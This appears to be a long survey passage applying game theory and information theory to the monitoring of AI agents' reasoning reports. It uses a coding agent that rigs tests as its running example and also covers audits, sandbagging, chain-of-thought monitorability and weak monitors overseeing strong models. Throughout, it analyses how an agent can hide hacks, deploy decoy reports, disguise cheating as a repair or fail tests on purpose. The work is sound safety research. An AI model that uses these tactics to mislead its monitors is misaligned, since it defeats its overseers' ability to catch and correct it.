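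A sender can explain its rule to the listener, but the explanation is itself cheap talk. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, consider it unrealistic to assume that the listener in an open dialogue already knows the rule, so they have the persuader describe it during the conversation. A car seller, for instance, tells the buyer to assume that if the car is bad, there is an 80% chance the seller is lying and a 20% chance the seller is being honest. The buyer can then calculate how far to trust the seller's praise. In one setting, DeepSeek-V3.1 won acceptance 98% of the time when it spelled out such calculations, compared with 58% for a plain appeal. But a seller who always lied could give the buyer the same percentages. The success rate counts how often listeners accept, so it doesn't show whether they were right to.

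A track record is a better substitute. In *Persuasion for the long run*, a long-lived sender talks to a series of short-lived receivers who see a public record of its past accuracy. If the record contains every piece of feedback, disciplining the sender often requires punishments that lower its payoff. If the record contains only coarse summary statistics, the sender can achieve any outcome it prefers to ordinary cheap talk, up to full Bayesian persuasion, without that loss. This works only if the sender has a stake in its future record. A developer does, but a model that training rewards one run at a time may not.

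A deployed model therefore resembles a committed sender in that its reporting rule is fixed, but training may not have chosen that rule as a committed sender would. The learner in Calvano and colleagues' work doesn't choose its rule that way. If the agent wants approval on every run, the monitor gains nothing under either cheap talk or persuasion, but the two theories predict different evidence. A committed agent would genuinely confess to 5/12 of its hacks, and someone who found those confessions might easily mistake them for honesty.

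### Reports that cover many facts

A committed sender has little reason to be helpful when reporting a single yes-or-no fact. Many reports cover several facts, though, and the monitor can then benefit. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, by Yachbes and Tardos, derives a limit on that benefit. In a coding version of the model, an agent reports on *n* modules, each either clean or broken. The monitor marks each module clean or broken and earns a point for every correct mark, while the agent earns a point for every module marked clean. The agent sees the state of all the modules and commits to a reporting rule. Both kinds of error count equally for the monitor, so it marks a module clean if the module is at least 50% likely to be clean.

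Let *R*₀ be the number of modules the monitor can expect to mark correctly without a report. Yachbes and Tardos prove that under a rule that is best for the agent, the monitor can expect to mark at most (*n* + *R*₀)/2 correctly. The report therefore closes at most half the gap between *R*₀ and perfect accuracy. Since the monitor can expect to get at least half the modules right by guessing, the report can increase the expected number of correct marks by a factor of at most 3/2.

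The proof begins by adding the two sides' points. On a broken module, exactly one of them scores, the monitor if it marks the module correctly and the agent if it doesn't. On a clean module, either both score or neither does. Their expected total is therefore at most *n* + *P*, where *P* is the expected number of clean modules, and the monitor can expect at most that total minus the points the agent can guarantee itself.

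The agent can use a decoy by drawing a second, imaginary set of module states from the prior and reporting both sets without saying which is real. Each set is equally likely to be real, so the monitor marks a module clean if it is clean in either set, since it then has at least an even chance of being clean. A module that is clean with probability *p* is marked clean with probability 2*p* − *p*². No rule could raise that probability above the smaller of 2*p* and 1, and the decoy always gets at least halfway from *p* to that maximum. The agent's best rule must do at least as well as the decoy, and subtracting the amount the decoy achieves from the combined total gives the bound.

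If the modules' states are independent, the monitor gains nothing from the report, because the agent can treat each module as a separate trial and mislead the monitor about it as much as the prosecutor misleads the judge. The gain is also small when the states are nearly independent. If every combination of states is at least 1 − η times as likely as it would be under independence, the monitor gains at most η points per module.

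Correlation helps the monitor because the agent has to use one message for all the modules. Yachbes and Tardos construct a six-module case in which the monitor marks 3.1 modules correctly on its own and 3.9 with the agent's report, an improvement by a factor of 39/31, or about 1.26. If 1 means clean and 0 means broken, two of the six possible states are 100101 and 100110. From one of the agent's messages, the monitor learns that the state is one of these two, with equal chances. The monitor then marks both of the last two modules clean, although one of them is broken. But it also learns that the second and third modules are broken, which the agent would have preferred to hide.

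The largest possible improvement therefore lies between 39/31 and 3/2. The theorem limits how much the monitor can gain but doesn't promise any gain, despite the word "guarantees" in the title. The bound also applies to the rule that is best for the monitor among those that are equally good for the agent. The numbers would change if a missed hack were five times as bad for the monitor as a needless review, as in the earlier example.

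### Several senders

A monitor may get more from several misaligned senders than from one. Collina and colleagues study a user who can talk to several AI models, each with its own aims. The developers choose their models' conversation rules at the same time. The user then learns the rules and responds as well as possible. The key condition is that the user's utility function lies near the convex hull of the models' utility functions, up to an added constant, meaning that some weighted average of the models' aims comes close to the user's.

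Their example is a doctor who consults models sponsored by drug companies. Each model's objective combines good treatment for patients with a bias toward its sponsor's drugs. Because one sponsor's sale is another's loss, these biases cancel out if all the companies take part, and the average of the models' objectives matches the doctor's own.

Suppose a single well-aligned model could lead the user to the best action, and it wouldn't matter which developer supplied it. In an equilibrium, no developer gains by switching to that model's rule, so the weighted average of their payoffs cannot rise if one of them switches. Since this average approximates the user's own payoff, the user must already be doing about as well as with the aligned model. The shortfall is at most twice the approximation error. Collina and colleagues prove a similar result for a user who evaluates the models first and then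 relies only on the best one.

Two copies of a coding agent that always aims for approval offer no such assurance, because every weighted average of their aims also favors approval on every run. An agent that gains from approvals and a critic that gains from reviews don't meet the condition either, since neither's gain depends on whether the run was a hack. But they could still reveal everything if both know the truth and can commit to disclosing it. If their reports left the monitor in some doubt about a run, the critic would gain by disclosing everything when the monitor was approving, and the agent would gain by doing so when it was reviewing, so only full disclosure is stable. The convex-hull condition is therefore sufficient for a good result but not necessary. Collina and colleagues describe earlier work by Ravindran and Cui (2020) that finds full disclosure between opposed senders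 under other conditions.

Both arguments require informed senders. The models in Collina and colleagues all see the same information. A second model that reads a coding agent's transcript may have no more information about a hidden hack than the monitor has, and it cannot threaten to disclose a hack it hasn't found.

Collina and colleagues found some evidence for the convex-hull condition. They used up to 100 rewordings of one prompt to create models with slightly different judgments about ethical scenarios and films. The best weighted combination matched the original judgments substantially better than any single version did, and they found the same when they compared combinations of language models with human answers to opinion surveys. But models made by rewording one prompt tend to err in different directions, while models that learned from similar rewards may share errors that averaging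 would not remove.

### Commitment that sometimes fails

So far the sender has been either bound by its rule or free to ignore it. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies a sender who is bound only some of the time. The sender announces a reporting rule, and the report follows it with probability χ. Otherwise the sender sees the facts and chooses the report freely. The receiver knows χ but cannot tell whether the report followed the rule.

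In the coding example, suppose the agent announces that it will confess a share *s* of its hacks. When the rule doesn't bind, it confesses none, so the actual confession rate is χ*s*. This rate has to reach 5/12 to win approval. If the rule binds half the time, the agent must announce that it will confess 5/6 of its hacks. It still gets approval on 87.5% of runs, and the monitor's cost is still 1. As χ falls towards 5/12, the announced rule becomes stricter, but the approval rate and the monitor's cost don't change. At χ = 5/12 the agent has to promise to confess every hack. Below that, even this promise isn't enough, and approvals drop from 87.5% to zero. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that a sudden collapse like this can occur, for some prior and some level of credibility, whenever the sender has something to gain from persuasion.

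When the reader has more than two actions to choose from, a less credible sender can be better for the reader. In their main example, a head of state wants a firm to invest as much as possible and commissions a report from the central bank. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm makes a large investment if it thinks the economy is at least 75% likely to be good, a small one if the chance is between 25% and 75%, and none if it is lower. A large investment is worth 2 to the head of state and a small one is worth 1.

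If the bank is fully independent, the leader commissions a vague report that is right 75% of the time. The firm makes a large investment after good news and a small one after bad news, for an average of 1.5. Its expected profit is ¼, the same as with no report. If the leader can tamper with the report a third of the time, good news from that report no longer justifies a large investment, so the leader commissions one that reveals the truth whenever nobody tampers with it. Good news is then right 75% of the time, and bad news is always right. Average investment falls to 4/3, but the firm's profit rises to ⅓ because it no longer invests after bad news. If tampering becomes any more likely, good news is no longer convincing, and the most the leader can get is a small investment every time.

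A developer's record of keeping reasoning away from rewards does not directly measure χ, because in this model a failure affects only the report where it occurs. But when training accidentally rewards 8% of an AI's chains of thought, the updates change the weights that produce all of them, so the damage could be far more or less than 8%.

### A reader that holds back

Commitment by the reader works differently. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies someone who makes decisions from data that people can manipulate, such as a lender using credit scores. The more weight the lender gives to the score, the more borrowers work to improve it, and the less the lender can learn about them from it.

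Suppose a monitor estimates the true quality *t* of each run from a score *x* for how trustworthy its reasoning looks. Its estimate is β*x*, so β is the weight on the score. Agents polish their reasoning in proportion to this weight, and some are better at it than others:

*x* = *t* + β*g*,

where *g* is an agent's skill at polishing. Both *t* and *g* are measured from their averages and are independent of each other. If everyone polished equally, the monitor could just subtract the difference, so the trouble comes from the variation in *g*. With a variance of 1 for *t* and ⅞ for *g*, the mean squared error of the estimate is (1 − β)² + ⅞β⁴.

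| Weight on the score (β) | Weight that the resulting data would justify | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.88 |

If a monitor has never used the score, its data are unpolished and justify giving the score a weight of 1. Once the monitor applies that weight, agents start polishing and the error is 0.88. If the monitor keeps refitting its rule to new data, the weight settles at 0.7, where the data justify the weight already in use. Frankel and Kartik use the same two weights in their illustration.

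The monitor can do better still by committing to a weight of 0.6. Because 0.7 is the best weight for the data it produces, going slightly lower adds almost no error if agents' behavior stays the same, and agents respond by polishing less. The error falls to 0.27. The score is then more informative, so the best weight for the new data would be 0.76. The monitor has to stay at 0.6 anyway, since raising the weight would bring the polishing back. This is harder with many readers, because each could raise its own weight with little effect on how much agents polish.

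This kind of restraint doesn't help in the approval game. Even if the monitor commits in advance to an approval rate for each report, the agent sends whichever report gets the higher rate, so the monitor can remove the reason to lie only by ignoring the reports. In the lender's problem, the score keeps some connection to the truth because manipulation has limits, and restraint keeps it within them. The monitor can instead commit to random audits, which let it punish false reports directly.

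A developer that promises not to reward or punish reasoning text is also holding back from using a manipulable signal. Like the lender, it is most tempted to break its promise when the promise is working. If a model openly plans its hacks, penalizing those plans looks like an easy way to stop them. The lender has to give up some accuracy in its decisions to discourage manipulation. But the developer's promise covers only training, so it can in principle avoid this trade-off by giving the reasoning no weight in the reward and full weight in monitoring.

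That separation holds only if the monitor's decisions don't affect training. If reviewed runs earn less reward, or if the developer discards model versions that the monitor flags too often, the reasoning comes under pressure, as it does when rewards for the final answer also shape the reasoning. In the lender's problem, by contrast, the only pressure on the score comes from the weight the lender gives it.

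The case for a small weight doesn't carry over well to training either. In the table's example, the error from polishing grows with the fourth power of β, so a weight of 0.1 would do almost no harm. Borrowers stop working on their scores when the gain no longer justifies the effort. Training has no such stopping point, since it can keep reinforcing a small advantage over many updates. A weak penalty on suspicious reasoning might therefore eventually have much the same effect as a strong one.

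A promise of restraint also doesn't make a model honest, though it can preserve whatever tendency to confess the model already has. If approval has no effect on the agent's reward, the agent neither gains nor loses by confessing. Full honesty is then an equilibrium, and could save the monitor the whole 0.7 per run, but silence is an equilibrium too.

Borrowers respond to what they believe about the lender's policy, so the lender has to convince them that it will hold back. Training changes a model's weights only through the rewards the model actually receives. A developer that keeps its promise to hold back therefore gets the benefit even if the model has no information about the promise, and one that accidentally breaks it still does the damage. The developer instead has to convince outsiders who rely on the monitor, and they may have only the developer's word, as the car buyer has only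 the seller's.

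## Verification, audits and the cost of a false report

A coding agent that reports completing its task can attach a test log, and the monitor can rerun the tests. Economists call a message *hard evidence* if the sender can withhold it but cannot fake it. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) give essentially the same argument for why senders tend to disclose all their hard evidence, even when much of it is unflattering.

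### Silence as bad news

In the earlier scoring problem, the true figure is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the agent always wants a higher score, cheap talk leaves every run with a score of 0.5. In a variant of this problem, the agent also has a log that proves the true figure, which it can attach or leave out.

If every run left out its log, every run would score 0.5, so an agent with a run at 0.8 would do better to attach its log. Once all the runs above 0.5 have logs, the runs without them average 0.25, so agents with runs between 0.25 and 0.5 also gain from attaching theirs. The average for runs without logs then falls to 0.125, and the process continues until it reaches zero. The monitor learns the true value of every run because each agent discloses its log to avoid being scored with worse runs.

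In Milgrom's version, a salesman on commission can conceal any data about a product but cannot misreport it. He can always disclose everything, so in equilibrium he never makes a report that sells less than full disclosure would. But the buyer's estimates must average to the prior, so they cannot be too high for some products without being too low for others. Every report must therefore lead to the same estimate as full disclosure.

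The buyer has to assume the worst result consistent with the salesman's report. If the salesman reports that at least 60% of tests passed, the buyer assumes that exactly 60% did. The game also has an equilibrium in which the buyer ignores all the salesman's reports. Milgrom rules it out by requiring the buyer to act on any relevant information received.

Skepticism still helps when the reader has little time. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only *k* of the available pieces of data. In one equilibrium, the salesman shows the *k* most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that none of the rest is better than the worst one shown. A monitor with time for ten of an agent's hundred test results should likewise expect to see the best ten.

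### When there may be nothing to show

The argument fails if the monitor cannot tell whether a log exists. Milgrom notes that the buyer in his model can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and leaves the case where the buyer cannot verify it for later work. Dye (1985) studied that case with a sender who sometimes has no evidence.

Suppose a share *q* of runs lose their logs in a crash that has nothing to do with their quality. A run without a log may now be a good one, so the monitor can no longer score it zero. Agents with logs hide them if the true figure is below some cutoff *t*, and *t* must equal the average quality of the runs that arrive without a log. Those are the crashed runs, which average ½, and the hidden ones, which make up a share (1 − *q*)*t* of all runs and average *t*/2. Solving for the cutoff gives

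*t* = √*q*/(1 + √*q*).

If crashes destroy the logs of a quarter of runs, the agent withholds the logs from the worst third of the rest. Half of all runs are then reported without a log, and the agent withheld the log in half of those cases. Even if crashes destroy only 1% of logs, the agent can hide the worst 9% of the remaining runs.

Confessions raise a harder problem because an agent that hacked can give hard evidence by pointing to the rigged line of code, but an honest agent has no matching document to show that its run contains no hack. The monitor can treat silence as a bad sign only if honest agents would have disclosed something, and they have nothing to confess. Disclosure therefore works in the approval game only if honest runs can produce something that hacks can't, such as a pass on tests the agent has never seen. If every honest run could do this, the monitor would review only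 the 30% of runs without that evidence, at a cost of 0.30. If a tenth of honest runs could not, it would review those as well, at a cost of 0.37.

### What a monitor can check

A monitor can directly check only some of the claims in a reasoning report. It can redo a calculation, rerun a test suite or compare a list of edited files with the files themselves, but it has no similar check for a motive. If an agent writes that it treated certain inputs as special cases because the specification asked for this, the monitor can look up what the specification asks for, but not whether that was the agent's reason. A claim to have considered no other approach is as hard to verify as the salesman's claim to have reported everything. Redoing a calculation also doesn't show whether the model relied on it, which researchers test by altering the written steps.

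Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, separates verification, which limits the claims an agent can substantiate, from monitoring, which generates evidence about what the agent is like or what it does. A coding environment that records every command is a form of monitoring. The record exists whether or not the agent would choose to share it, so the problem of the missing log doesn't arise for anything the environment records. The record shows what the agent did, but the agent's report is still needed to explain why.

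### Random audits

A monitor may be able to check any given claim but lack the resources to check them all. Random audits solve this problem if lying carries a penalty. Suppose training gives the coding agent a reward of 1 for an undetected hack, 0 for a hack it confesses, and −4 for a hack that it reports as clean and the monitor then finds. The monitor reviews every confessed hack and audits a share *a* of the clean reports. An audit is an ordinary review, so it lowers the monitor's payoff by 1 and always finds a hack if there is one. Audits don't reduce the agent's reward on honest runs.

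Hiding a hack earns the agent (1 − *a*) − 4*a* on average, or

1 − 5*a*.

At an audit rate of 20% this is zero, the same as confessing, so the agent has no reason to lie. If it confesses every hack, the monitor pays 0.30 to review the confessed ones and 0.14 to audit a fifth of the honest 70%. Its cost falls from 1 to 0.44, which is most of the way to the 0.30 that it would pay if it knew the truth. (An audit rate of 21% would make honesty strictly better for the agent, at a cost of 0.447.)

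Harsher penalties allow fewer audits. With a penalty of 9 instead of 4, the monitor needs to audit only 10% of clean reports, and its loss is 0.37. Weaker audits have to be more frequent. If the penalty stays at 4 but an audit catches only half of hidden hacks, the monitor has to double its audit rate from 20% to 40%, and its loss is 0.58. If an audit catches fewer than a fifth, no audit rate is high enough. With the original payoffs, the monitor would do better to approve everything than to audit if hacks made up less than about 5% of runs.

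The monitor also has to keep auditing even when stopping would raise its payoff. If the agent confesses every hack, every clean report is true, so each audit finds nothing and lowers the monitor's payoff by 1. A monitor free to choose would stop. The agent would then gain by hiding its hacks, which would give the monitor a reason to resume auditing.

Without commitment, both sides randomize in equilibrium. The agent hides enough hacks that a clean report is 20% likely to be false, which makes the monitor indifferent between auditing and approving. The monitor audits 20% of clean reports, which makes the agent indifferent between hiding a hack and confessing it. The agent confesses 5/12 of its hacks, the same share as if it could commit to a reporting rule, and the monitor's loss returns to 1.

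A developer can make the missing commitment by fixing the audit rate in software, though it will face pressure to cut audits that keep finding nothing. Training makes this commitment easier to keep, because only audits during training change the model's weights. A deployed model with fixed weights will therefore not start lying as soon as the audits stop. This helps little if the model is honest only when it expects an audit.

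These audits also put optimization pressure on the report, since a false "clean" lowers the reward. The pressure favors honesty as long as the penalty depends on what the audit finds in the code rather than on the report's wording. Even then, it favors hacks that audits miss, so the audits have to improve as the agent does.

### Checkable claims in a trading simulation

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, combine checkable claims with random audits and test the combination on language models. In their model, an agent gains *V* if it gets a bad proposal accepted and loses *L* if an audit exposes it. With a detection probability *p*, and if true and false reports cost the same to write, lying doesn't pay when

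*p*(*V* + *L*) ≥ *V*.

For *V* = 1 and *L* = 4 this gives the 20% of the coding example. (Their full inequality also includes the cost of writing each report, but with the signs reversed, so that lies that are more expensive to write would need more auditing. They should need less.)

In the test, one copy of GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, plays a Trader and another plays a Risk Manager. The Trader submits a proposal with a short text and a few fixed-format claims about its intent, its confidence and whether the risk is within the limits. About half of the proposals comply with the rules but come within 8% of a limit. In a comparison condition, the Trader submits only the proposal. The Risk Manager rejects proposals without claims unless they are comfortably within the limits.

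Without the Trader's claims, the Risk Manager approved at most about 9% of borderline proposals, compared with more than 96% with them. Bad proposals made up no more than 1.2% of approvals in any of the reported variations. Bańka and Chudziak conclude that partly verifiable claims make coordination possible and that the threat of audits keeps those claims truthful.

The evidence is better for the first conclusion than for the second. Without audits, the claims raised the two agents' combined payoff in borderline cases from 0.24 to 1.64, a gain of 1.40. Auditing every proposal increased the gain only to 1.61, and did so because it lowered the payoff without claims more than the payoff with them.

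The paper's deterrence inequality also predicts lies that did not appear. In the main tests of incentives, the Risk Manager audited 30% of proposals, so the chance of detection was at most 30%. Deterrence would have needed 33% with the standard payoffs (*V* = 1, *L* = 2) and 67% with the payoffs meant to tempt the Trader (*V* = 2, *L* = 1). A Trader that followed its payoffs would have lied in both tests, yet bad proposals made up only 0.2% and 0.4% of approvals. About a fifth of audited proposals failed in each test. If those proposals had contained convincing lies, the Risk Manager would have approved similar ones among the 70% it did not audit. Since it approved hardly any, the Trader was probably admitting most violations in its claims, which allowed the Risk Manager to reject them.

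Two features of the design also limit the first conclusion. Every borderline proposal was compliant, so any message that persuaded the Risk Manager to approve would have raised the payoff. Bańka and Chudziak also acknowledge that they had no condition with free text alone, which makes it hard to separate the benefit of checkable claims from the benefit of saying more. They also assume that audits are perfect. In the simulation, an audit can even check the Trader's intent because the program assigned it, but nobody has such a record of a trained model's intent.

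### When lying is expensive

Audit penalties are one reason why a false report may cost the sender something. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, also mentions the effort of falsifying records and people's dislike of lying, and studies what such costs do whatever their source. In the version closest to the scoring problem, the agent has a bias *b*, reports a figure *m* and has the loss

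(*a* − ω − *b*)² + *k*(*m* − ω)²,

where *a* is the monitor's score, ω is the true figure and *k* sets how expensive lies are. With *k* = 0 this is the Crawford–Sobel model, in which reports can be informative only if *b* is below ¼. With lying costs the limit rises to *k* + ¼.

At a bias of 0.3, for example, cheap talk conveys nothing. With *k* = 1, Kartik's equations give the following reports and scores:

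| True figure | Agent's report | Monitor's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 or more | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Nearly every agent exaggerates, but the monitor corrects for it. If an agent at 0.30 told the truth, the monitor would take it for a worse agent that was exaggerating and score it at only 0.11. The agent therefore incurs a penalty for an exaggeration that gains it nothing. The monitor still learns the exact figure for agents below 0.60, but those above all claim 1, the highest possible report. Kartik proves that some agents at the top will make the same claim however large *k* is. The monitor's expected loss is about 0.005, compared with 0.083 if it learned nothing. With *k* at 0.1, the monitor can distinguish only the worst 5% or so of runs from the rest, and the reports remove about 16% of the loss it would have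 without them.

Kartik then lets the sender stay silent or make vague claims at no cost, and assumes that the sender always wants to look better. In the equilibria he constructs, the receiver treats a vague claim as the lowest figure it covers. The outcome approaches full disclosure as the cost of lying rises, but as that cost falls toward zero, everyone claims to be the best and the receiver learns nothing. Hard evidence and cheap talk are thus the two ends of a scale that measures the cost of lying.

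When there is more than one sender, the kind of cost affects how each responds to the others. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that, under some conditions, if hiding or falsifying information is costly, each sender reveals more when others do. If disclosure is costly instead, as when an agent has to spend computing time on extra tests, senders reveal less when others reveal more, and adding a sender can leave the receiver worse off.

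### Reasoning that has to appear in the text

Lying may have a cost for a model even if nobody imposes one. Korbak and colleagues distinguish a model's *propensity* to think out loud from the *necessity* of doing so on tasks it cannot otherwise complete. In a transformer, a result from a high layer can get back to the lower layers only if the model writes it down and reads it again, so a long enough series of steps that each depend on the last has to pass through the text. Models also learn during their initial training to use words roughly as people do, so the steps are readable by default.

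A model that leaves its working out of the report can't use that working as memory. Korbak and colleagues expect this constraint to help with many of the most severe risks, such as sabotage or a model copying its own weights to another computer, because these require planning and avoiding detection.

In the coding example, this makes hidden hacks less attractive but doesn't make confession more attractive. Suppose the agent can choose whether to hack. An honest attempt earns the reward 60% of the time, and a hack planned openly earns nothing because the monitor reviews it. If a hack is so intricate that it works only 40% of the time without written planning, the agent does better by working honestly. A simple hack that works 95% of the time without any planning still beats honest work, so the monitor needs another way to deal with it. Auditing 10% of clean reports, with the same penalty of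 4, would lower the simple hack's average payoff from 0.95 to about 0.48, below the 0.60 from honest work.

The protection is therefore weakest for easy misbehavior. An agent needs little reasoning to delete a failing test or return a constant, and Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms need difficult reasoning. As developers trust models with more important tasks, a single short action may do great damage.

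An agent can also leave its motive out of the text even when it has to write out the steps. To rig a grading function, it may have to work out in writing which value the function should return and where the program calls it. It doesn't have to write that it is cheating, and it could describe the same steps as a repair. This kind of lie takes only a few words of false explanation, and the agent can still use the text as working memory. Even on hard tasks, the incriminating part of the reasoning may stay in the network's activations.

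How much a model can do in its activations depends on its design and may increase. Researchers have built models that pass information back through the network as lists of numbers instead of words. Such a model might not need to write down any of its thoughts, and would then lose nothing by hiding them. Developers should therefore measure how much a model loses by giving a misleading report, for each model and task.

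### Abilities as evidence

Abilities are easier to prove than motives. A model can prove that it has an ability by solving a hard problem, but failing doesn't prove that it lacks the ability, because it may have failed on purpose, which is known as *sandbagging*. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) builds a theory on this asymmetry. It treats abilities as a form of hard evidence, because a more capable AI can pass for a less capable one but not the reverse. A report in this theory is any behavior that a developer can take into account before deployment, including test scores.

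One of their examples shows when such a test is worth running. The right action ω is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An AI with bias *b* prefers ω + *b*, and its capability *c* is the largest action it can take. The developer tests the AI and then sets a cap on its actions, such as a spending limit. If the developer knew *b* and *c*, it would set the cap at the lower of 1 − *b* and *c*, so a more biased AI would get a tighter cap.

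Take two equally common AIs, a weak one with a capability of 0.7 and a strong one with a capability of 1. Suppose first that the strong one is more biased, with a bias of 0.4 compared with 0.1. The developer would like to cap the weak AI at 0.7 and the strong one at 0.6. But the strong AI could then deliberately fail the test to get the higher cap. To prevent this, the developer has to set the strong AI's cap at least as high as the weak one's. The developer's best option is then to cap both at 0.7, which it could have done without a test.

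If the biases are swapped, the developer wants a cap of 0.6 for the weak AI and 0.9 for the strong one. The strong AI has no reason to pretend to be weak, and the weak one would like a looser cap but cannot pass the test for it. The developer therefore does as well as if it knew everything about both. Bergemann and colleagues prove that, for a continuous range of capabilities, testing achieves this full-information result if bias falls as capability rises and is useless if bias rises with capability. If bias rises with capability over some of the range and falls over the rest, the developer has to give some AIs with different capabilities the same cap.

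The test measures ability, and the developer infers bias from the relationship between the two, which the developer is assumed to know. Two AIs with equal ability but different aims could each produce any test result that the other could. The example is therefore most useful to a developer that already has a good idea of which models to distrust. Tian extends the framework to interactions over time, in which an AI's current conduct affects what the developer later lets it do. This gives the developer another way to reward good behavior, but a biased AI can also behave well until it gets more freedom.

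### A weak monitor for a strong agent

Bergemann and colleagues also study a weak monitor that oversees a stronger AI, the actor. The actor again knows the right action and wants to exceed it by the amount of its bias. The monitor doesn't know the right action and may have its own bias, but it observes the actor's bias exactly. Bergemann and colleagues suggest it might do this by reading the actor's chain of thought.

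They compare three powers that a human could give this monitor. It could approve the actor or replace its choice with a fixed default, choose which actions to allow, or set the actor's rewards. More power lets the monitor correct the actor more precisely, but toward the monitor's own aims. Suppose the monitor's bias is 0.1 and the actor's is either 0.3 or zero. If the monitor has only the power to approve, it accepts both actors, so the human's expected loss is 0.09 with the biased actor and zero with the unbiased one. If it can set rewards, it makes either actor overshoot by 0.1, for a loss of 0.01. The human should therefore grant only the power to approve if the actor is less than about 9% likely to be biased, and the power to set rewards if it is more than about 12% likely. In between, the human should let the monitor choose which actions to allow.

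The human can do better by restricting the monitor to a menu of reward schedules, each designed for a particular bias in the actor. The right schedule cancels the actor's bias exactly, while a wrong one sometimes leads the actor to take an extreme action that hurts the monitor far more than it could gain by cheating. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the monitor will always pick the right schedule, and the actor will take the right action, even if the human knows only an upper limit on the monitor's bias.

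The proof assumes that the monitor knows the actor's bias, which is much of what a reasoning report is supposed to reveal. If the actor can make its reasoning look harmless, even an honest monitor will choose the wrong schedule. The extreme actions then increase the loss, because an honest mistake leads to them just as a lie does. In the version that Bergemann and colleagues illustrate, the upper extreme action is 1.8. If the monitor puts the actor's bias at 0.25 when it is 0.30, the actor takes that action 5% of the time. The human's expected loss is then about 0.036, roughly the same as with an actor that has a bias of 0.19 and no oversight.

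## Information limits on what a monitor can learn

Even an honest monitor can do damage if it misreads the reasoning of the AI it oversees, and the economic models mostly leave this problem out. Information theory describes how much any reader could learn from the text, taking the AI's habits as given. *Information-Theoretic Conditions for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability and Methods for Improving It*, a workshop paper, lists two requirements for successful monitoring. The reasoning must contain enough information about the property being monitored, and the monitor must be able to extract it. Anwar and colleagues give the theory in full.

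### How far a report can raise accuracy

Their model has four variables. *X* is the prompt, *Z* is the report, *O* is the output (here the finished code) and *Y* is the property the monitor wants to know, such as whether the code rigs the tests. The AI reads *X*, writes *Z*, and then produces *O* from both. *Y* depends only on *X* and *O*. The monitor sees *X* and *Z* and guesses *Y*, and its accuracy is the share of guesses it gets right.

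The mutual information *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) is the amount by which the report reduces uncertainty about *Y* for a reader who already has the prompt. For a yes-or-no event with probability *p*, the uncertainty in nats is −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*). That comes to 0.69 for a fair coin and 0.61 for a run with a 30% chance of being a hack. Anwar and colleagues prove that the report raises the accuracy of an ideal monitor by at least zero and at most

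√(2*I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*)).

The expected gain in accuracy from reading a report cannot be negative, because the monitor can always ignore the report. The monitor's chance of guessing right is the highest probability it assigns to any answer. Reading a report replaces its prior with a posterior, and this highest probability can rise by no more than the total absolute difference between the two distributions. By Pinsker's inequality, that difference is at most the square root of twice their Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure in nats of how far one distribution is from another. Averaged over all reports, the divergence equals the mutual information between the report and the answer. Since an average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average, the expected gain is at most the square root of twice the mutual information.

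In the coding example, a monitor without a report does best to guess "honest" every time, and is right 70% of the time. If the agent confesses 80% of its hacks, the report carries about 0.40 nats and accuracy rises to 94%. If it confesses only 20%, the report carries about 0.08 nats and accuracy rises to 76%. The theorem would permit far larger gains:

| Confession rate | Information about hacking (nats) | Gain in accuracy (points) | Limit from √(2*I*) | Limit from Fano's inequality | Decision value |
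|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.08 | 6 | 39 | 7 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.21 | 15 | 66 | 16 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 0.40 | 24 | 90 | 25 | 0.46 |
| 100% | 0.61 | 30 | 111 | 30 | 0.70 |

Accuracy starts at 70%, so it can rise by at most 30 points. The square-root limit exceeds 30 points, and so adds nothing, once the agent confesses more than about 12% of its hacks. This limit can be halved, because probabilities sum to one and so no single probability can change by more than half the total absolute difference. The halved limit is nearly exact when hacks make up half of all runs and each report shifts the monitor's estimate only slightly, but it is still loose in the coding example.

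A second result from the same paper gives a much tighter limit here. It uses Fano's inequality, which limits how uncertain a reader can remain if its guesses are usually right. For the monitor to be wrong in at most a share *e* of runs, the report must carry at least as much information as the original uncertainty minus the uncertainty of an event with probability *e*. Anwar and colleagues use this to show how fast the required information grows with accuracy. If a hack is as likely as not, 70% accuracy requires at least 0.08 nats, 90% requires 0.37 and 99% requires 0.64, out of a possible 0.69. The result also limits the accuracy that a given amount of information can support, and in the table that limit is within two percentage points of what the monitor achieves.

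### Accuracy and decision value

At a confession rate of 20%, below the 5/12 threshold, the report improves the monitor's accuracy by six percentage points but has no value, because it doesn't change which runs the monitor should review. A run without a confession still has about a 26% chance of being a hack, so the monitor should review it even though "honest" is the best guess. The accuracy gain comes from confessed hacks, which the monitor would have reviewed anyway.

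A monitor can also be useful without improving accuracy. Suppose one kind of report leaves a 10% chance of a hack and appears in a third of runs, while the other kind leaves a 40% chance. The best guess is "honest" after both, so accuracy stays at 70%. But the monitor can now approve runs with the first kind of report, which reduces its expected loss from 1 to 0.83. A monitor with 70% accuracy can therefore reduce expected loss by a sixth while one with 76% accuracy is worthless. Accuracy weights a missed hack and a false alarm equally, though few developers would consider them equally bad. The theorem's only conclusion that holds for every set of losses is that zero information gives zero decision value.

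### Information about the wrong thing

A report can be highly informative about the output and useless to the monitor. Anwar and colleagues show this by splitting the information into two parts:

*I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*) = *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) + *I*(*O*; *Z* | *Y*, *X*).

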